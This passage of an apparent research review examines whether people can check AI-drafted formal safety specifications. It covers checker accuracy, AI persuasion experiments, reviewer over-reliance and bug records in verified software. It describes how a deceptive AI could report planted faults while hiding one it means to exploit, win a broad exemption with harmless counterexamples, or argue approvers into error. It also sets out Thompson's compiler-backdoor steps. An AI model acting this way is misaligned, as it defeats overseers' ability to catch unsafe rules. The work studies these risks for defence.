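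The tests covered two sets of programming tasks and three model configurations. Compared with the strongest alternative, the method raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0 percent in relative terms on the easier set, HumanEval+, and by 42.9 percent on the harder one, LiveCodeBench. On the more lenient of two scoring rules, 52 to 81 percent of the accepted specifications were correct on the easier set and 50 to 69 percent on the harder one, depending on the model. With voting, the shares were 42 to 70 percent on the easier set and 28 to 61 percent on the harder one. Even after a solver had proved that two separate formalizations agreed, between about a fifth and a half of the accepted specifications did not pass the tests.

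The method also approves few specifications. It approved one for 29.8 percent of the easier tasks and 8.8 percent of the harder ones, compared with 73 and 49 percent for voting. These low rates are mostly justified, because the first drafts included a correct specification for only 39 and 13 percent of the tasks, and leaving a safety rule unresolved is far better than approving a wrong one.

### Errors that checkers share

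Dai and colleagues measured how often two wrong specifications were wrong in the same way. With one notation, this happened in 25.2 percent of pairs on the easier tasks and 10.1 percent on the harder ones. With two notations, it fell to 21.9 and 5.7 percent. Adding the second notation removes some shared errors but leaves many. The specifications in both notations come from the same ten drafts by the same model, and most of the wrong approvals occurred on tasks where no draft was right.

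Using different models may help, but Dai and colleagues cite evidence that errors coincide across models too. Adding checkers that miss the same errors helps as little as adding approvers who all make the same mistake.

In the claimcheck experiments, having Gemini both write the description and judge it did no visible harm. The averages changed by at most 1.1 points. This is mildly reassuring about honest mistakes, but it is little evidence about deception, because two copies of a model with a hidden aim could both recognize a fault and deliberately let it pass. None of these experiments included a checker that was trying to get a bad specification accepted.

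Disagreement between checkers can be more useful than agreement. One task was to determine whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the description did not specify the answer when the word to look for is empty. In one of Dai's notations, eight of ten formalizations gave "no" for that case, while in the other all ten gave "yes". A user who saw only one set would have thought the answer was settled. Comparing the two shows users that they have to decide the case themselves, because further computation cannot decide it for them.

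### Counterexamples and assurances

The results so far mostly concern how often a checker is right, but when nobody can trust the checker, the kind of answer it gives matters more.

Suppose an untrusted AI system reviews the rule that a DNA synthesizer enforces. It may report that the rule permits a particular dangerous sequence. Software can confirm that the rule permits the sequence, and biologists can judge whether the sequence is dangerous. Neither check depends on the AI system's honesty. But the system may instead report that it found nothing missing from the rule. This is an assurance about every sequence that the rule permits:

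for every x, permitted(x) ⇒ not dangerous(x)

Proving this would require a formal definition of "dangerous", which is another specification that people would have to check against their intent. Without that definition, they can only repeat the search or trust the system's result.

Proof tools have a similar asymmetry. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) test specifications by asking a model to prove that they accept particular outputs. A successful proof is reliable evidence, because a proof checker confirms it, but a failure may mean only that the model could not find the proof. The best model, from late 2025, wrote specifications that passed all the tests for 28 percent of 164 tasks. This figure may understate the quality of its specifications, because the same model could complete the proofs for correct outputs on only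 30 percent of the specifications that human experts had written.

Yang and colleagues count a specification as too weak if a model proves that it accepts a wrong output, but they require no proof if the model judges that it rejects the output. A pass therefore depends partly on the model's unproven judgment. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it would be a poor way to approve a safety rule if the model had something to gain.

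Counterexamples suggest a sensible way to use untrusted AI systems. People can ask many of them to look for faults in a specification and reward each genuine fault they find. One honest and capable system is enough to expose a fault, even if all the others stay silent. The only drawback of adding more systems is the time people spend on false alarms, and software can reduce this by dismissing any reported case that the specification does not permit.

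If no attacker reports a fault, that is good evidence that there is none only if at least one attacker could have found a fault and would have reported it. Planted faults, like those in the claimcheck test set, test whether an attacker can find faults of that kind. They show less about whether it would report a real fault, because a system that recognizes the planted faults can report all of them and keep quiet about one it hopes to exploit.

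Genuine counterexamples can also mislead. An AI system could try to weaken a rule by presenting a hundred harmless sequences that the rule forbids, such as a vaccine ingredient, and then proposing a broad exemption that covers all of them along with one pathogen. The approvers could verify every case they saw, but they would still have to decide whether the exemption is safe, which is the kind of claim they cannot verify.

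### What is left for people to judge

These tools still depend on human judgement. The scoring in Spec-Harness relies on a program that somebody already accepts as correct, claimcheck relies on a request that somebody wrote, and the solver in Dai's method establishes only that two formulas agree. In each case, a person must decide whether the program, request or formula used for comparison expresses what people want.

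When nobody is trying to deceive anyone, the tools leave people less to judge. Developers judged roughly twice the share of programs correctly after answering TiCoder's questions about a few outputs. Someone who would struggle with temporal logic can read claimcheck's account of a formula and see that the formula removes the wrong end of a list. Automated scoring catches preconditions that exclude everything and missing postconditions, which a tired reviewer might overlook. Such tools are worth using for anyone who writes formal safety rules today, since even a checker that misses one fault in ten is better than most of the people in the experiments.

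Against an adversary, much of the judgement shifts from the approver to whatever prepares the material the approver reviews. An approver who relies on an English description trusts the model that wrote it, so that model joins the trusted base unless people can check the description themselves. Judging a few selected examples likewise requires trusting whatever selected them. This may still be worthwhile, because it is easier to monitor one small translation model that receives only a formula, without the original request, than to teach every approver to read formulas.

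Dalrymple wants people to draft specifications with assistants no smarter than humans, but the strongest judge in the claimcheck comparison was also the most accurate. The two-step method eases this conflict somewhat because it helps weak judges most. It cut the gap between the best and worst of three judges from 22–40 points, depending on the language, to 12–15. A cautious institution could therefore use weaker models that it has more reason to trust and lose less accuracy than it would without the method. It would still lose some, and a more capable adversary would look for the faults that the weaker models miss.

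The initiative assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up this work without being trusted blindly. In the thesis, Ammann treats how much the agents can help people as an open question, because it depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

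## Experiments on AI persuasion and on reviewers who rely on AI

An AI assistant with a hidden aim could wait for people to overlook a fault or try to talk them into accepting one. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI systems will probably be able to manipulate people. Researchers can test this by assigning an AI system a conclusion, letting it talk with people, and counting how many come to agree. The test doesn't require a formal definition of manipulation, which Wei Dai thinks is out of reach. The large experiments of this kind concern political opinions, quiz questions and conspiracy theories rather than formal specifications, so they are only indirect evidence about approvers.

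### Chatbots against trained persuaders

In an early experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either each other or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move toward its position were 81.7 percent higher than in debates between people. That would raise an even chance to about 65 percent. The estimate was rough, with an interval from 26 to 161 percent. Without the personal information, GPT-4's lead over human debaters was small enough to be due to chance.

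A far larger experiment suggests that personal information is less important. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, left them 11.8 points closer to its assigned position than a control group. Giving models information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. Conversation had a larger effect, and was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. An approver who reads a written case is therefore probably safer than one who discusses it with the system that wrote it.

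In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practiced for the equivalent of two afternoons against the AI that had beaten them. The table gives the average shift each group achieved relative to an unrelated chat, and how much further the AI moved people.

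| Human persuaders | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader in the first two studies did better than the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

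When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, its lead disappeared and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Hardware can enforce a coarse cap on how much and how fast a system writes without anyone defining manipulation, and this result is the best evidence so far that such a cap would do some good. But the cap only brought the AI down to the level of the best-prepared humans in the experiment.

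Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month. This suggests that meta-contracts could guard against persuasion by requiring a second vote several months after the first, with no contact between the voters and the system in between. A single vote on the day of the conversation would reflect nearly the whole effect. The delay would not help, however, with an exception that takes effect at once, just as the donors did not get their money back when their enthusiasm faded.

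### True and false conclusions

A persuasive AI would be less dangerous to approvers, and might even help them, if false conclusions were much harder to argue for than true ones. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using 1,242 people and two-choice questions. Quiz takers earned money for right answers. Their partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human partners earned money whenever they succeeded.

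Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5 percent of the time and with human partners 59.9 percent of the time. Accuracy was 70.2 percent for people working alone, 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the right answer, and 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one. The loss was larger than the gain, but people working alone also gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude corrected about 41 percent of the errors that people would have made alone and overturned about 22 percent of their right answers, so by this measure it was more effective when arguing for the right answer.

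A quorum magnifies even this weaker effect. If five approvers decide by majority and err independently at the rates in this experiment, each is wrong about 30 percent of the time when working alone, and the majority is wrong about 16 percent of the time. When each has separately talked with a deceptive Claude, the individual rate rises to 45 percent and the majority's to about 40 percent. Majority voting does little to reduce errors when each approver is right only slightly more often than not.

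The truth has less of an advantage when people start out undecided. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against, a difference in size well within chance. Very large changes of mind were more common toward the truth, at least for a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. It moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points when arguing against a theory, and 7 percent when arguing for one.

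Approvers of formal specifications are probably more like these undecided people than like the quiz takers. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study approved about half of the incorrect assertions without anyone trying to persuade them, so they had little firm knowledge for a persuader to overcome.

More persuasive systems also tend to make more false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the instructions that made models most persuasive, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The false claims don't seem to explain the added persuasion, since telling another model to make things up produced more false claims but no more agreement. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and a persuader's share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt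 that their partner had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on whoever builds and deploys the system.

Developers can limit how much AI persuades people of false claims. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favor of conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at about 11. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theories and usually argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when it was told to raise belief. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 followed the same instructions and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Rebutting the false claims in a second conversation also worked, leaving people with less belief in the theory than they had at the start. All of these remedies assume a developer who wants the system to be honest, or a second system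 that can identify the false claims.

People in the last of these experiments also drafted a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory changed what they were willing to post far more than arguments for it did, although both changed private belief by about the same amount. This result is more encouraging for approvers, who have to put their names to a decision, because people may be more careful about what they endorse in public than about what they believe. It is unknown whether this caution extends to signing a technical document that few outsiders will read.

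### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

Approvers who work with the same assistant for months might learn not to trust it. In Liu's experiment, Claude's lead over human partners began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. Most of the decline was on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied what people need in order to learn whether an assistant is reliable. Participants answered science, logic and probability questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant that was right every time, half the time or never. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Those who didn't get this feedback failed to learn which assistant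 to trust, following the one that was always wrong 48 percent of the time and the one that was always right 38 percent.

Feedback did not fully protect people. Even after the assistant had been wrong four times out of four, participants in the first experiment adopted its answer in 61 percent of cases on the questions they were least sure of. Switching at random would have produced about 40 percent. They also could not tell incompetence from deceit. Although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them, participants rated honest error and deliberate misleading as almost equally likely explanations for its wrong answers (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale).

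People who approve specifications mostly lack the feedback that made quiz takers more careful, so they are less likely to become careful in the same way. A quiz taker learns the right answer within minutes, but a missing condition in a safety rule may go unnoticed for years. An institution could supply some of this feedback by planting faults in specifications and telling approvers afterward which ones they missed.

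### Reviewers of code and medical images

An assistant may not need to argue to get flawed work accepted. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that edits the program directly. Each person received two correct programs, two that failed the automatic checks, and two with a silent defect, meaning that they passed the checks but violated a requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

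Participants found and fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51 percent in the next three. For 79 percent of the defects they missed, participants gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. A passed check here resembles an accepted proof because the result was true but covered less than the participants assumed.

Participants were more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a program that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference held up after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the difference is real, it supports the worry that a long run of sound specifications makes reviewers careless.

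In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63 percent of 203 professional developers said they required approval or warnings before an agent took a risky action, but 69 percent agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code agents produce. Ammann hopes that a small team could audit a much larger number of agents, but this depends on finding a way to review their output other than reading it line by line.

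Having software review the code first is one candidate, with mixed results. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review. Those who had one concentrated on the places it flagged. They found more minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. The models have improved greatly since then, but a better automated reviewer would give people even more reason to look only where it points. An adversary would benefit if it flagged harmless oddities on one page and missed a serious flaw on the next.

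The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

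Pathologists in another experiment were much harder to mislead. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments of tissue samples made with AI support. The pathologists switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7 percent of all assessments. The two experiments differ too much in their tasks and in how they counted errors to tell which result is typical.

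### Expertise, time and incentives

Expertise helps in most of these studies. In Dissanayake's experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of coding agents made no difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that over-reliance was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The four studies in its collection with no sign of over-reliance all tested experts on such tasks. It suggests that many participants in earlier studies were online workers with no reason to check carefully.

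A trial in real clinics supports this more hopeful view. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Physicians who had its assistance wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not, so they apparently weren't copying its assessments. But nobody deliberately gave these physicians wrong advice, so the trial cannot show how they would have handled it.

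The evidence on time is harder to interpret. Programmers who caught a silent defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, but some of the extra time went into repairing it. Time pressure did not make the pathologists give way to wrong advice more often, but it made their resulting errors larger. Effort clearly matters, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. An approval form that takes one click to accept but requires a written justification to reject would have the same fault.

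*The Capability Transfer* (2026) summarizes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, with 3,132 participants and AI advice that was almost always wrong. In one experiment, people declined to judge in 35 percent of answers without AI and 1 percent with it. Paying people for accuracy raised both their accuracy and their willingness to say "I don't know", but by about as much with AI advice as without, so it did not remove the advice's influence. "I don't know" is often the right answer for an approver, and institutions may need to make it respectable to say so.

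Questioning an AI assistant may not be a reliable check on its work. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that when 244 management consultants challenged a language model's analyses, the model defended those analyses harder instead of reconsidering. A co-author of the research told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", which goes well beyond the evidence. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, points out that the model was GPT-4 from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. The result is still a reason to take doubts about a specification to someone other than the system that drafted it.

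### From chatbots to superintelligence

An AI does not need to be superintelligent to break a guarantee that is meant to hold whatever people are led to believe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, raised the error rate of people with money at stake from 30 to 45 percent, so any rule those people could waive would have been less safe. It is not yet known how much further a far more capable system could raise the rate.

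There are good reasons to expect AI persuasion to level off. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points. At that rate, a millionfold increase would add fewer than 10. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable gain from size among the commercial models, which differed in how their developers had refined them. They also cite theories of communication that say there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded. If AI's advantage over expert humans comes from writing more and faster, as the 2026 results suggest, greater intelligence may add little to it, since readers can take in only so much. A persuader must also reach its target, and most people will not spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot without being paid.

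The fitted line makes this case look stronger than it is. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because of later training, which is more than a hundredfold increase in computation would be expected to add. Costello's two experiments with standard models also suggest that newer models are more persuasive. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points, and the three newer models that complied raised it by 16 to 23, although the procedures differed somewhat. With training aimed at persuasion, a model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. That last result raises a difficulty for Dalrymple's plan to draft specifications with assistants no smarter than humans, because an assistant can be very persuasive even if its reasoning ability is modest.

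The average shift on a political scale may also be the wrong quantity to extrapolate, because an adversary who needs three signatures only has to persuade three people. In the experiments, the AI could not choose its targets or try again after a failure. It talked with strangers, usually once, on a topic someone else had chosen. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that most of the research concerns public policy and participants in Britain and the United States. Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box role plays, in which he played a confined AI and talked some of his opponents into letting it out, are only anecdotal evidence because he kept the conversations secret.

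The more serious worry is that a stronger system could find arguments that nobody can fault. Costello and colleagues found a small version of this. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Checking each sentence would have found most of what those people read accurate, although the conclusion was nearly always false.

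Any argument for a false conclusion has a false premise or a faulty step. If the argument is formal, a proof checker will catch a faulty step, so a capable deceiver would put the falsehood in a premise. A premise such as "this DNA sequence is harmless in people" might take a laboratory months to test. Other premises can't be tested at all, such as those of the philosophical argument that Wei Dai imagines persuading a fortress owner to give up their own goals. Saying that nobody can fault an argument then means only that nobody the approvers can consult can find the error before they have to decide, which is much weaker than saying that the argument has no error.

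No experiment has measured how often a system far more capable than its audience could meet that standard. Approvers could protect themselves by never acting on a premise they cannot test independently, however good the argument sounds, but this would work only as long as nobody talked them out of the policy. It would also lead them to reject an honest system's warning about a real gap in the rule if they could not test the evidence for it.

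## Bug records of formally verified software and formal mathematics

If proof checkers reliably catch faulty steps, bugs in verified software should appear only where the proof assumes that something people supplied is correct. Researchers have tested this by looking for bugs in software with a machine-checked proof and recording where each one was.

### Three distributed systems and a compiler

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system stores copies of data on several servers and must keep those copies consistent even when messages are lost. The researchers read the code and the specifications, wrote test cases, and ran the programs with a tool that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail.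 When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool passed any program if the prover crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A check repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail |

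Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would deliver a client's whole request. Networks often deliver a request in pieces, and the server crashed when it tried to read an incomplete one.

IronFleet's faulty build tool stopped reading the verifier's report at the line giving the number of errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. It would then certify even a program that asserted something false. The prover did crash in practice, because the developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

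IronFleet's developers disputed one of the specification bugs. Their specification did not require a server to execute a repeated request only once, although their code ensured this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include this requirement. They added a comment to the code to make that clear. Whether the gap is a bug therefore depends on what users expected.

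Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs and found no mistakes in how the verified systems implemented their protocols, the notoriously difficult rules servers use to coordinate. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 such mistakes. Those systems were much larger and had many more users, so the researchers warn against comparing the counts directly. One of Verdi's bugs did occur while verified code was running. A function generated from that code ran out of memory when a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

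Six years earlier, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, had found a similar pattern in CompCert, a verified compiler. (A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor.) They generated random programs, translated each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two compilers disagreed, at least one was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. One of CompCert's bugs affected this line:

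return -1 <= (1 && x);

The part in parentheses is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the result should be 1, but CompCert produced code that returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which reads the program before the verified part translates it. Two more arose because the formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert produced a number that was too large, but the next tool in the chain rejected it.

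Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified middle part of CompCert after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in that part. CompCert's main developer responded to the bugs they reported elsewhere in the compiler by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

### Cryptographic libraries in 2026

Newer records look much the same as those in these two older studies. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, also known as Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code. One of them, a byte-order mistake, caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

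The other four bugs were in the specifications and proofs. Those in the verification of ML-KEM, an encryption method meant to withstand quantum computers, included a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step and a false proof. For a related signature method, the specification of multiplication was wrong. The proofs for a faster version took that specification as an axiom, so they were unsound.

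Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, and CE Labs disagreed sharply over the earlier findings. The firm's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) quotes and disputes CE Labs' statement that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". As with IronFleet, whether the statement is true depends partly on whether a specification counts as part of the verified code. Excluding it makes the statement easier to defend but much less useful to a customer, who wants to know whether the encryption works.

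Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports that by April the firm's count had risen to sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects. The firm then examined Hax, which translates the libraries' code into a form a proof checker can handle. A fault in Hax matters more than a fault in one library because it can affect everything developers verify with the tool. In August, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76234* (2026) listed further fixes to libcrux, including one for a component that failed to check secret keys properly.

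Some evidence also favors the company. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that HACL*, an older verified library, has had "several bugs" in nine years of use. That is a very low rate for 245,000 lines of verified source code. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed considerably in how they documented the limits of their proofs, whether they reran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered.

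Users can easily misjudge what a proof covers. *who watches the watchers* (2026) describes a crash in lean-zip, a file compression program with proofs about its compression and decompression. A 156-byte file could have a header giving the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashed trying to reserve that much memory. Nobody had verified the part of the program that reads the header. A proof that decompression reverses compression covers files that the program compressed, but an attacker can send a file that no compressor made.

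### What seL4's proofs take for granted

The operating-system kernel seL4 has an unusually good record, and its developers publish a list of what could still go wrong. They have proved that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. For some processors, the proofs also cover the machine code and show that the kernel keeps programs from reading or altering each other's data without permission. In their account of the proofs, the developers report that since completing the first one in 2009 they have found no functional correctness defects in the 10,000 lines of verified code, but have found small defects in every class of unverified code.

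According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the guarantee depends on these conditions, among others:

- About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code, in the version for Arm processors, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- No attached device overwrites the kernel by writing directly to memory.
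- Secrets can leak only through channels that the model includes.
- The proof checker has checked this particular proof correctly.

The developers know that the condition about secrets is false, because a program can leak information through the timing of its actions. The proof of confidentiality is valid only for the channels in the model. The developers also had to work out for themselves which conditions make the kernel's own use of memory safe. They tell readers, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

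Such a list of assumptions can get shorter. An early paper on the project, *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, listed the correctness of the compiler as an assumption. The team has since built tools that prove, for some processors, that the compiled program matches the C code. They think that further work could remove the other assumptions about software, but that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

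In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, accepts that no proof can close the gap between a specification and what people expect of it. The team narrowed the gap by proving that the specification enforces particular security properties, but somebody had to choose and formalize those properties too.

According to the same article, published in March 2026, the verified kernel cannot crash if the assumptions hold. In July, seL4's release notes (2026) announced a fix for a crash that affected all previous versions on some 32-bit Arm processors, including verified configurations. The processor keeps copies of recently used memory in a cache, and the kernel sometimes performed maintenance on this cache without checking that the memory was still available. A program with enough permissions could exploit this to crash the whole system.

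The proofs assumed that cache maintenance worked, so the crash did not contradict any theorem. But it does show that an assumption can be correctly listed and still be wrong for years. The most dangerous flaw fixed in that release was in an unverified configuration, where a virtual machine and the program managing it could together run their own code inside the kernel. Work on new proofs uncovered some of the other bugs.

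The seL4 developers review the unverified parts by hand and run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. Users rely on mathematics for the verified code and on the developers for the rest.

### Thompson's compiler and the small checker

Code review has a blind spot that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He showed how to hide a back door where no amount of reading source code would reveal it:

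1. Alter the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Alter it again so that whenever it translates a compiler, it inserts both alterations into the result.
3. Translate the altered compiler into machine code, install it, and restore the original source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean. But the installed compiler reinfects every compiler built with it, and every new copy of the password program has the back door. Thompson concluded that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than to trust any statement about it.

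He also carried out the attack inside his own organization. According to the notes in *Trusting Trust*, someone in another department noticed that a small bug in the back door made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The investigators rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, which removed the back door without their realizing what it was.

A compromised compiler could produce a proof checker that accepts any proof containing a secret pattern, even if the checker's source code had been proved correct. The maintainers responsible for the trusted base therefore include whoever supplies the compiler, the operating system and the processor.

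The main reply is that a checker can be tiny. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that inexpensive and extremely reliable hardware can check proofs, and the Metamath checker they cite has 300 lines. A competent programmer could read that in an afternoon, rewrite it in another language and run it on a different processor. A hidden back door would then have to be in both versions. David Wheeler used a similar idea against Thompson's attack, in work mentioned in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture. His method is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the source again, and compare the output bit by bit with the suspect compiler.

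This is a good reply, and it makes attacking the checker much harder. But the 300 lines of Python don't include the Python interpreter or anything beneath it, so the second version helps only to the extent that it runs on a different software and hardware stack. A synthesizer or AI chip with a single built-in checker also can't cross-check a result unless its designers add another checker and decide what happens when the two disagree.

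### False proofs that checkers accepted

Lean has several independent kernels, the core programs that accept or reject proofs. The official one is written in C++, and others are written in Rust and in Lean itself. According to Lean's June 2026 presentation, disagreement between two independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof, although it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. According to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel discarded certain unused parts of a definition before checking them. A program that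 bypassed Lean's usual checks and sent a definition directly to the kernel could hide an invalid expression in those parts.

The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel in Rust. Nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar's proof was constructed so that the old nanoda wrongly accepted the expression that the official kernel ignored. Kumar thinks the timing was coincidental but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its developers had copied that part of the design.

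More bugs followed. The table compares the Collatz bug with three that Lean's release notes of August 2026 describe.

| Flaw in the official kernel | Did nanoda share the problem? |
|---|---|
| It discarded parts of a definition before checking them | No, but the false proof also exploited a separate bug in an older nanoda |
| It misjudged whether some expressions were propositions | Yes, nanoda accepted the false proof |
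| Its answer to whether two expressions were equal depended on earlier questions | No, nanoda caught both known exploits |
| A counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory | No |

The third flaw came from a shortcut in the kernel's equality test. The test sometimes missed that two expressions were equal, which is harmless because it leads only to rejecting valid proofs. To avoid repeating work, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, then treated everything in a group as equal. The order of the tests could then change their results, and a carefully built input used this to derive False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the flaw using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for it.

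The second flaw took two repairs because, after correcting the faulty test, the developers found that another file still contained the old version. The same release updated an arithmetic library that had known bugs, which the developers had inherited through an old software package. These were all ordinary mistakes in maintaining a program, and nobody doubted the theory behind Lean.

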